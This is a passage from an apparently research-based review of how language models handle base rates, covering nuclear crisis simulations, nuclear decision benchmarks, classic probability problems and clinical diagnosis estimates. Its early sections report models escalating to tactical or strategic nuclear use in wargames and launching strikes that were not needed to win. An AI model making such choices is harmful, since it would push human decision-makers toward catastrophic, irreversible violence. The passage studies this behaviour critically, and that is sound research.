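| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use, on the battlefield | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
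| Threat of strategic strikes | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out strategic war | 14% (3 games) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Press accounts tended to conflate nuclear signalling with tactical nuclear use, which is very different behaviour. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gave the 95 per cent figure for "nuclear weapons", though it mentioned tactical weapons elsewhere. The university's own announcement, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), made confusion easy because it gave the same percentage, correctly, for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with tactical use.

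A Tom's Hardware headline said the models launched strategic strikes three times. Gemini chose one of these strikes. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a lower option and the simulation's accident rule raised it to all-out war. The rule gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving up one to three steps. A critic objected in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that these accidents could only escalate, and counted 46 of them. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the totals for lower thresholds if those totals include moves the rule raised.

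The ladder ranks a threat against cities above the battlefield use of a nuclear weapon, so a model that made such a threat without having fired anything would still count as having crossed the tactical threshold. The 95 per cent figure may therefore be slightly too high.

The figure also counts whole games, not individual actions. According to the same critic, no model chose tactical nuclear use or anything more severe in more than 11 per cent of its actions. Games averaged about 31 actions, and if each action had an independent 10 per cent chance of crossing that threshold, 96 per cent of games would cross it at least once. The actions were not independent, but the calculation shows how a fairly uncommon choice can occur in nearly every game.

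The models never used any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadline games also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

### Answers that change from run to run

Concerns about escalation date back to older models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) put several of them in charge of fictional nations and found that most escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases to using nuclear weapons. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running the same prompt again, could change a model's decision.

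In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested both problems on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country being advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, which gave about 380,000 responses.

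In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The share of nuclear recommendations ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended a nuclear attack in under 2 per cent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. These low rates are only weak evidence against Payne's results, because each response was a single decision, with no opponent to beat and no series of turns in which to escalate.

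All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent the runs included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A single answer is therefore a weak guide to what such a model would recommend the next time. Jensen and colleagues set no correct answers and collected no human ones for comparison, so the benchmark can't show whether 8 per cent is too high or whether 23 per cent is worse than the result from a panel of generals.

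### Willingness to escalate and misjudged probability

A model may recommend a launch because it assigns a high posterior probability to an attack or because it has a low threshold for launching. In most of these simulations, the crisis is real within the story, so they measure a model's willingness to escalate but not the probability it would assign to an ambiguous warning being real.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides the clearest example of differences in launch decisions that base rate neglect cannot explain, because its vignettes involve no warning of an attack or uncertainty about one. The model advises the only nuclear power in a two-player game, its opponent cannot retaliate, and a launch guarantees victory. In one version, the model's side is certain to win even without launching. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs of that version,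 and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese.

Even "First Strike", the scenario in Payne's study that sounds most like a missile warning, gives the models little to estimate. Each leader's prompt describes credible intelligence that the enemy is preparing a massive nuclear attack, and states that failure to act first means certain destruction. It doesn't include how often such intelligence has been wrong. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once, in this scenario, by the fourth turn. That may be appalling strategy, but a model that accepts the prompt as true has no low prior probability of attack to neglect.

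The models in Payne's study had to forecast their opponents' moves. On average, GPT-5.2 expected less aggression than it met, while Gemini expected more. Gemini also made an error that is nearly the reverse of base rate neglect. Over many turns, GPT-5.2 had made threats it did not fully carry out, and Gemini cited this record when it predicted a conventional attack on the final turn of one game. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. The record was a sensible prior for an ordinary turn, but Gemini should have compared GPT-5.2 with other sides about to lose at a deadline.

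The accidents could have provided a proper test of base rate neglect. An opponent saw only that the other side had jumped several steps, and had to guess whether the jump was deliberate. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of nuclear-level moves accidentally become such jumps and that a rival deliberately makes one 5 per cent of the time. A sudden jump is then about twice as likely to be an accident as a choice. Payne reports that the models could not tell the two apart, but there are no stated probabilities to compare with the known accident rate.

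The benchmark has a similar gap. Averaged across models, nuclear recommendations made up 31 per cent of responses when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The difference may reflect an assessment that North Korea was in greater danger, that its doctrine permits earlier threats, or that it had more to lose, but the recommendations alone don't show which. Another simulation included an early warning signal, but *Age of LLM* (2026) reports that the signal never went off in any recorded match, so the simulation doesn't show how models would respond to one.

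### A test that would measure base rate neglect

Researchers could test directly for base rate neglect by giving a model the same warning many times and changing only the stated prior and the sensor's false-alarm history. They would ask for the probability of an attack and a recommendation, and record the two separately. In some runs they should ask only for the recommendation, because having to state a probability first may change the decision.

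The table shows what a correct model would return for a sensor that detects 99.9 per cent of attacks. It assumes that missing an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless check of other sensors, and that a mistaken strike is ten times as bad as a missed attack.

| Stated prior | Posterior if 0.1% of harmless cases cause alarms | Posterior if 1% do | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 9% | Check |
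| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% | Check |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.0001% | Dismiss |

A strike is wrong in every row. The first two rows have the same recommendation, "check", although their posteriors differ by a factor of up to 500, so a tester needs the model's stated probabilities to tell whether it used the prior at all. Moving from the first row to the second should divide the posterior odds by about 100. If the odds fall only by a factor of ten, the model is giving the prior an exponent of one half, and if they don't change, it is ignoring the prior. Comparing the two posterior columns tests how the model uses the evidence, since ten times as many false alarms should divide the odds by ten.

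A history of 400 alarms that were all false is already evidence about how likely the next one is to be real, so a model that combines it with a prior from the same records may count those records twice. The tester should therefore state the false-alarm rate as a share of quiet periods, such as 40 alarms in 40,000 quiet days. Given Bar-Hillel's pumping-station result, the tester could also try presenting the low prior both as a remark about attacks in general and as a fact about this particular sensor.

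The test needs both real attacks and false alarms, for reasons that a study of weather warnings illustrates. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) replayed real official alerts alongside quiet days. Given the alerts and a neutral prompt, the model never told users that conditions were calm when they were not. However, it also raised some alarm on 87.5 per cent of the quiet days. Even with perfect sensitivity, an alarm from that model would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.14.

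### Does a model treat a game as a game?

The models in these simulations may escalate because escalation is how to win. In Touchent's prompt, the scenario is an academic game that the leadership expects to win, and in Payne's games the more escalatory move gains territory. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. Its AI players kept finding ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received new tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side was given an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson say they cannot identify the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and the players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu.

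A rival explanation is the training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve and contains much less about backing down or accepting defeat. League and Dawson propose to decide between the explanations by running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, varying the goals and the format of the moves. This experiment would be inexpensive and seems the obvious next step.

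The objection is a good reason not to read Payne's percentages as a forecast of what a model would advise in a real crisis, but they are still relevant. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) accepts that nobody is giving nuclear codes to ChatGPT and is more concerned with models that advise human strategists. Advisory models are also given goals. If one sentence about winning is enough to change their advice, whoever writes their instructions needs to know that.

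The objection applies differently to probability estimates. Stories and tests about missile warnings often include an attack, so a model that recognises a test may reasonably rate an attack as far more likely than it would be during an ordinary shift at NORAD. Its high estimate would then reflect the base rate of attacks in such stories and tests. Stating the prior in the prompt reduces this problem if the model treats the prior as true. A tester can check by presenting identical numbers once as a puzzle about two invented countries and once as an entry in a long, routine watch log. The answers should be the same, and any difference would measure how much the setting affects the estimate.

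## Probability problems in which the base rate is stated

When a prompt states the prior, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, a model has a much easier task than a duty officer. It has nothing to estimate, so a wrong answer must come from how it reads or combines the numbers. Models became much better at these problems between 2022 and 2024. But most of the problems are short and well known, and the lowest prior in the main studies is 1 per cent.

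### The mammography problem

The most familiar exercise of this kind concerns breast cancer screening. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave chatbots a version in which 10 of every 1,000 women screened at age forty have cancer. Of those 10, 8 get a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The question is how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. Of the 103 women with positive results, 8 have cancer, so the answer is 7.8 per cent. Someone who ignored the base rate and assumed even odds would answer 89 per cent.

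Talboy and Fuller asked the question in March 2023 and again in August.

| Chatbot | March 2023 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 7.7% | 40–50% |
| Bard (Google) | 10% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 7.8% |

ChatGPT-3.5 got worse and Bard got better, but with only one recorded answer per cell, it is impossible to tell whether the models had changed or just answered differently each time. The chatbots were also instructed to imagine being a human without reference materials and told that guesses were acceptable, which may have discouraged calculation.

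Bard's second answer was nearly right, but its working contained two arithmetic errors. It added 95/990 to 8/1,000 and got 0.0953, when the sum is about 0.104. It then divided 0.008 by 0.0953 and got 0.0783, when the result is 0.084. The errors may have cancelled by luck, or Bard may have reproduced the well-known answer from its training text.

A second version of the problem gives a stronger hint of memorisation. Talboy and Fuller removed the numbers, saying only that "very few" women have cancer and that some women with and without it test positive, and asked for a numerical guess. In March, ChatGPT-3.5 answered that "given the information provided" the probability was about 7.7 per cent. That figure could not have been worked out from the prompt, and the researchers reset the chatbot between questions, so it probably came from the textbook problem.

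In August, Bard clearly neglected the base rate when it answered the same question. It assumed that 80 per cent of women with cancer and 20 per cent of women without it test positive, and concluded that 80 per cent of women with positive results have cancer. Bayes' rule gives that result only if half of the women tested have cancer, and the prompt had said that very few do. If 1 per cent have it, Bard's assumptions imply that about 4 per cent of women with positive results have cancer.

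GPT-4 guessed 10 per cent. Talboy and Fuller mark this as an error and say it matches the incidence of the disease, but the incidence in their original problem is 1 per cent. The question gave no numbers, so it had no exact answer, and 10 per cent seems a sensible guess.

### Balls from a hidden cage

*Who is More Bayesian* uses problems with many combinations of numbers, so a model can't pass by remembering one answer. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) took the problems from older economics experiments with students. The experimenter secretly chooses one of two bingo cages by a random method such as rolling a die, which sets the prior, for example a one in three chance of cage A. In one design, two thirds of the balls in cage A and half the balls in cage B carry the letter N. The experimenter draws six balls, returning each one before drawing the next, and the participant says which cage they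 probably came from.

Suppose four of the six balls carry an N. This result is 1.4 times as likely from cage A as from cage B. The prior odds for cage A are 1 to 2, so the posterior odds are 0.7 to 1. Cage A therefore has a probability of 41 per cent, and cage B is the better choice. A participant who ignored the prior would put cage A at 58 per cent and wrongly choose it.

Mu and colleagues scored participants by efficiency, which is their chance of choosing the right cage divided by that of a perfect user of Bayes' rule. In both main comparisons, people scored above 96 per cent. GPT-3.5 scored 12.1 per cent lower than people when choosing a cage, and 21.9 per cent lower in a harder version that asked for a probability. GPT-4 roughly matched people, and GPT-4o beat them by 1 and 3.5 per cent respectively. In a smaller trial, o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored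 close to 100 per cent.

Judging by their written answers, GPT-3.5 often left out the prior, GPT-4 generally recognised that the problem called for Bayes' rule but made mistakes in the algebra, and GPT-4o made far fewer. These explanations fit the scores fairly well, although written reasoning can omit what drove an answer, as GPT-3.5's did in the North Korean launch experiment.

However, efficiency is a poor measure of base rate neglect. With a one in three prior and six balls, ignoring the prior changes the choice only when exactly four balls carry an N, which happens in about a quarter of rounds. A player who always ignored the prior would still reach about 93 per cent efficiency across all rounds of this kind. GPT-3.5 scored lower, so it must have made other mistakes as well.

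People can score highly while neglecting the base rate, for the same reason. Mu and colleagues also estimated the weights people gave to the prior and to the evidence, which are much like the exponents a and b in the odds formula. By one of their two methods, about half of the students in the Californian experiments gave the evidence roughly twice as much weight as the prior. The average efficiency of the whole Californian group was still 93 per cent.

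### Engineers and lawyers, with models as the participants

In a much broader study from January 2026, *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues put sixteen classic questions to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all released between 2022 and 2024. They collected 100 answers to each question from each model. On the ten questions about beliefs, the newer large models were about 41 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer rationally. Large models did better than smaller ones of the same generation by about 24 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

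One of the ten questions tests base rate neglect, using a sketch from Kahneman and Tversky's study. Jack is 45, conservative and careful, and enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The model estimates the probability that Jack is an engineer if the sketch came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and then if it came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bini and colleagues classed all 100 answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B as rational. They classed none of Claude 3 Opus's answers as rational. Ten per cent of Claude's answers resembled the typical human error, and the rest fitted neither category.

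The rational answer to this question is not obvious. As in the original study, the odds in the two versions should differ by a factor of 5.44. Answers of 90 and 62 per cent satisfy that rule, but so do 70 and 30 per cent, which repeat the numbers in the prompt and ignore the description of Jack. Bini and colleagues give no numerical rule for sorting the answers, so we can't tell from their results whether the successful models combined the prior with the description or copied the prior. The difference matters in triage, where a model that copied the prior would never respond to an alarm.

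The format also made the task easier. Kahneman and Tversky gave each version to a different group, but Bini and colleagues put both in one prompt and told the model to treat them as separate. The versions differ only in the numbers of engineers and lawyers, so showing them together makes it fairly plain that those numbers matter, whereas an analyst who reads a single alert has nothing to compare it with.

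Another experiment in the study resembles monitoring more closely. The models saw a chart of 40 past values of a fluctuating quantity and had to forecast later ones. After an unusually high reading, a good forecast usually moves back towards the long-run average, and it should move further when each value depends little on the previous ones. Forecasters who expect the high reading to last give too much weight to the latest evidence and too little to the average. This error is closely related to base rate neglect, although the model has to work out the average from the chart.

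GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value well, while the smaller models expected unusual readings to last too long. When Bini and colleagues asked for forecasts five steps ahead, the large models made the same mistake. They also did worse on short-term forecasts after the researchers described the underlying process in more detail. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro overreacted to recent data in this format even though they had passed the Jack question every time.

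### Consistent probabilities from GPT-5

Other well-known probability questions do not involve a prior. In the appendix to their study, Bini and colleagues follow the question about Jack with one about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. A model can avoid it without using Bayes' rule, so a low rate of conjunction fallacies is weak evidence that the model handles base rates well.

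This limits what can be learned from the most detailed comparison of people and GPT-5. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) used data from Americans who had estimated Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's chances of winning various states in the 2020 election. They had GPT-5 answer the same 78 questions while playing 553 of these people, matching each person's age, gender, education and home state.

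GPT-5 was much more consistent than people. It committed the conjunction fallacy in 18.8 per cent of the relevant judgments, compared with 58.5 per cent for people. It rated "A or B" as less likely than A or B alone in 18.7 per cent of cases, compared with 57.5 per cent for people. Its probabilities for the two candidates in a state almost always added up to 100 per cent, while people's totals were wrong by about 25 points on average.

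GPT-5 had some help with the totals. It answered the six questions about single states first, and the researchers let it see its seven most recent answers, so it could check one candidate's number against the other's. But people also answered these questions in a single block, and they still got the totals wrong.

A model's probabilities can add up to 100 per cent even if it severely neglects the base rate. For example, it could put the probability of an attack at 99.8 per cent and of no attack at 0.2 per cent when the true posterior probability of an attack is far below 1 per cent. The questionnaire included conditional probabilities, such as Biden's chance of winning Michigan if Trump wins Missouri. These could be used to test whether a model follows Bayes' rule, but Imannezhad and colleagues leave belief updating to future work.

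### A correct calculation and a harsh verdict

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* tests updating directly. Vitali and Banaji (2026) tell a model that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and ask for the probability that the man is the doctor. They then tell it that one of the two has recently performed surgery, and ask again. They also ask it what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery, which lets them calculate what the second estimate should have been. They collected 420 responses each from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and compared them with those of 294 people from an earlier study.

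Both models came close to the Bayesian answer, but the task was a poor test of whether they used the prior. In at least 99 per cent of trials, the models said that no nurses perform surgery. The likelihood ratio is then infinite, and anyone who has performed surgery must be a doctor, whatever the prior. People tended to say that a few nurses do, so their priors still mattered.

The same habit would be dangerous in triage. A model that treats "this sensor has never given a false alarm" as a false-alarm rate of zero will put the probability of an attack at 100 per cent the first time the sensor goes off. If the record covers 1,000 quiet days, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent. With a prior of one in a million, the probability of an attack after an alarm could then be only about 0.03 per cent.

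The order of the questions also affected Claude's answers. It put the probability at 100 per cent in all 210 sessions in which it had already said that no nurses perform surgery, but its median answer was 95 per cent when it estimated the probability first. Claude presumably had the same knowledge about nurses either way, but it applied that knowledge more fully when an earlier question had brought it up. The order affected people's answers less.

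In a second experiment, with 840 responses from each model, the models first solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated questions, they read about Person X, who had heard that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Claude gave it a 1 for fairness and justness every time.

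Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used gender in their own estimates and then condemned someone else for doing so. A plausible explanation is that a request for percentages in a fixed format resembles a statistics exercise, while a request to rate someone who has made a claim about men and women resembles a discussion of sexism, which companies train their models to handle carefully. Vitali and Banaji predicted that Claude would be the harsher judge because Anthropic trains it on explicit moral principles. Claude was harsher, but the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot establish that this training was the cause.

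The charge of hypocrisy is also weaker than it seems. In the first experiment, the models nearly always said that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, so Person X is wrong to call the man more likely to be one and deserves a low mark for accuracy. This does not explain why the models gave such low marks for intelligence and fairness, or why their own estimates were sometimes below 100 per cent. The experiment seems to be better evidence that a model's answer depends on the form of the question than that the model holds two contradictory beliefs.

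This is still a useful warning for triage, because a model that correctly answers "How probable is an attack?" may not make the same calculation when asked "Was the analyst right to dismiss this alarm?", even though both questions require it.

### One problem written twice

A language model in a watch centre is more likely to receive a report than a probability exercise. The difference is easiest to see when both contain the same numbers. Here is an invented problem in the usual textbook form:

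> On any night there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a missile launch from Site 7. A sensor detects 99 per cent of launches and gives a false alarm on 0.2 per cent of nights without a launch. Tonight it has raised an alarm. How probable is a launch?

The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.002 = 495, and the prior odds are 1 to 99,999. The posterior odds are therefore about 1 to 202, a probability of 0.5 per cent. Ignoring the base rate, which amounts to assuming even prior odds, would give 99.8 per cent.

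The same problem might reach an analyst like this:

> At 02.14, the northern array registered a bright plume climbing from Site 7. Fuel trucks have stood at the gate since Monday, as they do every week, and the defence minister left the capital at midnight on the regular Thursday flight. The array detects 99 launches in 100. Staff on shift call the plume unmistakable. False plumes look the same and appear on 2 in every 1,000 nights without a launch. Sites of this type launch on about one night in 100,000. Is a launch under way, and should the duty officer wake the commander?

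The trucks and the flight are as likely on a quiet night as on a night with a launch, and false plumes look just like real ones, so these details leave the probability at 0.5 per cent. That is well above the 1-in-10,000 escalation threshold from the earlier examples. The right reply is therefore that a launch is almost certainly not under way, but that the duty officer should wake the commander.

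A model that solves the first version can fail on the second for several reasons. It may never start the calculation, because the note requires a yes-or-no answer and does not mention probability. It may give some weight to the trucks and the minister's flight because they fit the story of an attack. It may also neglect the prior, which comes late and concerns sites in general. People tended to set aside this kind of background information in Bar-Hillel's cab problem.

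The model may also find the right numbers and misread one of them. Suppose the problem says that a warning system gives a false alarm on 2 in every 1,000 nights without a launch. The model could take this to mean that 2 in every 1,000 alarms are false, and conclude that the current alarm is 99.8 per cent likely to be real. Ignoring the base rate leads to the same answer, so a tester who saw only the final answer could not tell which mistake the model had made.

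Real notes are harder still to judge, because they rarely state how common their details are. If the note did not say that the trucks come every week, their presence might be evidence of a launch. If trucks were 20 times as likely to be there before a launch as on a quiet night, seeing them would raise the probability of a launch to about 9 per cent. A researcher who adds vivid details without saying how common they are therefore cannot treat every higher answer as base rate neglect.

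A newer model that reasons at length may well extract the three numbers from the note, do the calculation and give the same answer both times, but none of the studies here tests this with matched versions of a problem. The closest evidence is that older models' performance changed when researchers removed the numbers, asked for a longer forecast or asked for a verdict on somebody else.

### Familiar questions and mild priors

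Jack's description was published in 1973, and the mammography problem is a standard teaching example. Training data probably includes both many times, along with their solutions. A model that has memorised only the answer will fail when the numbers change. If 1 woman in 1,000 has cancer instead of 10, and the test is equally accurate, the correct answer falls from 7.8 to about 0.8 per cent. A model that still gives a figure near 7.8 per cent is probably repeating a memorised answer.

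Remembering how to apply Bayes' rule is a real skill, unlike remembering an answer. The difficulty is recognising when to use it. The cage experiments vary the numbers to protect against memorised answers, but every problem has the same recognisable form, with two cages and a handful of balls. They cannot show whether a model would think to use the rule when it reads an incident report.

The priors are also far from those of catastrophes. The table compares two of the published problems with the invented launch from Site 7.

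| Problem | Prior | Correct answer | Answer from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage A, after four N balls in six | 1 in 3 | 41% | 58% |
| Mammography | 1 in 100 | 7.8% | 89% |
| Launch from Site 7 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 99.8% |

Ignoring the prior inflates the odds by a factor of 2 in the first row, 99 in the second and 100,000 in the third. Partial neglect can be almost impossible to notice when the prior is moderate. If a model raises the prior odds to the power of 0.9 instead of 1, it will treat a prior of 30 per cent as about 32 per cent, but a prior of one in a million as about four in a million.

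A model that works through the formula may make a different mistake, such as losing a zero. If it reads 1 in 100,000 as 1 in 10,000, the probability of a launch from Site 7 rises from 0.5 to nearly 5 per cent. Small probabilities give more opportunities for such slips, and a test that measures errors in percentage points will miss many of them. An answer of 0.1 per cent when the truth is 0.001 per cent is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it is a hundred times too high. With an escalation threshold of 1 in 10,000, the model would escalate an alarm that it should dismiss.

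These studies therefore leave extremely low base rates almost untested, and their models are no longer new. The most recent is GPT-5, from August 2025, and its test did not measure base rate neglect. Newer models can probably do the arithmetic at any base rate, but it is less certain that they will do it when the prompt doesn't look like a probability problem.

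## Medical diagnosis, where the model must supply the base rate

Alarms seldom come with a base rate, so a model that triages them usually has to recall or estimate one. Medical diagnosis is a good test of whether the model chooses the right one, because epidemiologists measure how common diseases are. A model can misdiagnose because it has the wrong base rate, fails to use the right one, or misjudges the evidence.

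### Three experiments with less and less information

Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave models probability questions with less information in each successive experiment. In the first experiment, the questions included every number needed, and the five strongest models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, averaged at least 93 per cent correct on 13 of the 16 questions.

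The prompts in the second experiment gave the base rate but not the strength of the evidence. Each described 100 professors, either 75 computer scientists and 25 humanities scholars or the reverse, and included a personality sketch of one of them, Jason. The model had to estimate the probability that Jason was a computer scientist. As in Kahneman and Tversky's study of engineers and lawyers, the strength of the sketch cancels when the two versions are compared, so their posterior odds should differ by a factor of 9.

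When the sketch was uninformative, GPT-4o answered 75 and 25 per cent, which is correct. When the sketch fitted the stereotype of a computer scientist, it answered 78 and 74 per cent, so the odds differed by a factor of only 1.25. In the odds formula with exponents, this corresponds to a weight of about 0.1 on the prior instead of 1. The averages that Li and Rui compiled from human studies imply a weight of about 0.4. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4o, although it had always passed the similar question about Jack, in which it saw both versions at once.

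Changing one word in the prompt, from "indicate" the probability to "compute" it, corrected GPT-4o and raised the factor to between 8.5 and 10. Li and Rui conclude that models have two modes of judgment, one that follows Bayes' rule and one that relies on resemblance. They suspect, but did not test, that training encourages the second because it often rewards a model for telling a better answer from a worse one, a comparison that contains no base rates.

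The third experiment is closest to triage because the prompt gave no numbers. Li and Rui wrote a sketch of a graduate student, Adam, to resemble someone in agricultural and veterinary science, a small field. Asked separately, GPT-4o estimated that 2 per cent of graduate students were in the field. It also estimated the probability of such a sketch at 81 per cent for students in the field and 75 per cent for everyone else, a likelihood ratio of 1.08. These estimates imply a probability of about 2 per cent that Adam was in the field, but GPT-4o answered 44 per cent. The answers are inconsistent, but it isn't obvious which is wrong. With a 2 per cent base rate, a likelihood ratio of nearly 40 would justify 44 per cent, and a sketch written to fit one field may well be stronger evidence than a ratio of 1.08 implies.

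Instructions to use Bayes' rule helped much less here. Only the last of four increasingly explicit prompts got GPT-4o to work through the calculation. It then used a prior of 10 to 30 per cent for a field where it had estimated 2 to 4 per cent when asked for the prior separately.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) also points to the starting prior. It measured the probability that small open models gave to "heads" as the next word after phrases such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. When prompts stated how often the coin landed on heads, models without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent, whatever the stated figure.

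When the prompt listed actual flips instead, the estimates moved roughly as Bayes' rule requires, with somewhat more weight on recent flips. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor starting priors rather than faulty updating. Predicting the next word about a coin is very different from judging a patient, but in both studies merely stating a base rate in the prompt often had little effect.

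### Before and after a test result

Doctors call the prior the pre-test probability and the posterior the post-test probability. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to estimate both for short cases that 553 clinicians had already answered. They ran each case 100 times. The table shows median answers beside reference ranges from the medical literature.

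| Case | Before the test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After a positive result: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
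| Hypothetical test, posed as a statistics problem | – | – | – | 2% | 2% | 95% |

GPT-4 solved the statistics problem, which most clinicians got badly wrong, but did much worse after positive results in three of the four realistic cases. In the heart case, it gave a correct prior of 3 per cent but a posterior of 69 per cent, which was far too high. That increase requires a likelihood ratio of about 70, while the reference ranges allow at most about 12. GPT-4 may have greatly overestimated the test's accuracy. Or it may have used a reasonable likelihood ratio but ignored the prior it had just given, since a ratio of only 2.2 produces 69 per cent when the starting odds are even.

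In the urinary case, the prior was wrong. The patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms, and the question described this as an infection. Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 probably accepted that diagnosis, whereas some clinicians recognised the mistake. The title of an alert could mislead a model in the same way. In the breast cancer case, GPT-4's initial estimate was several times too high, but its final estimate was within the correct range, perhaps because it remembered the textbook answer of 7.8 per cent.

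GPT-4 is now an old model, but there is recent evidence that language models have trouble with updating. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested a range of models on the changing records of intensive-care patients. The models reacted more strongly when a patient's breathing worsened than when it improved by the same amount, so a patient whose condition only fluctuated could seem to be in growing danger.

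Raising an earlier risk assessment from 10 to 90 per cent, with the current evidence fixed, moved the models' estimates by 26 percentage points. If the earlier assessment contained independent information, that shift was too small, unless the current evidence favoured one side by about 25 to 1. If the current evidence already covered everything behind the assessment, the estimates should not have moved. A model that monitors a series of alerts must distinguish these cases, or it will either neglect the prior or count the same evidence twice.

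### A textbook case that is probably something else

In a hypothetical example, a rare disease affects one person in a million and a common disease affects one in 100. A striking set of symptoms appears in 90 per cent of patients with the rare disease but in only 1 in 1,000 patients with the common one, and nothing else causes it.

| Among 10 million people | Rare disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
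| Patients | 10 | 100,000 |
| Patients with the symptoms | 9 | 100 |

These symptoms are 900 times as likely in the rare disease as in the common one, but the common disease affects 10,000 times as many people. The probability that someone with these symptoms has the rare disease is therefore 9 in 109, or about 8 per cent. Given 109 such patients, a model that judged by resemblance would diagnose the rare disease in all of them and misdiagnose 100.

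Now suppose developers train the model on 1,000 patients with each disease. Of the patients with the symptoms, 900 have the rare disease and one has the common disease, so the model learns that a patient with the symptoms has a 99.9 per cent probability of having the rare disease. In an ordinary clinic the correct figure is 8 per cent, but tests on cases from the same source as the training data would not reveal the error.

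Real collections can be skewed in this way because doctors publish unusual cases and specialists gather rare ones. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested models on a public collection of patients with genetic diseases. It has 4,780 cases of ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000, and 1,167 cases of less rare ones, 405 of which are a single disease, neurofibromatosis type 1. They did not train models on the collection, but a model trained on it without correction would learn that ultra-rare diseases are about four times as common as the others.

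Such collections can also make a wrong prior look like a strength, because ignoring prevalence helps when every patient in the test group has a rare disease. *MoBayes* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with a system that combines a smaller GPT-5.4 model with symptom tables that ignore how common each disease is. The combined system did about equally well on common and rare diseases, while GPT-5.4 alone did much worse on the rare ones. The paper attributes this gap to common diseases appearing more often in GPT-5.4's training text. That may be part of the reason, but a model that applied Bayes' rule perfectly would also tend to do worse on patients with rare diseases, because the most probable diagnosis is often a common one.

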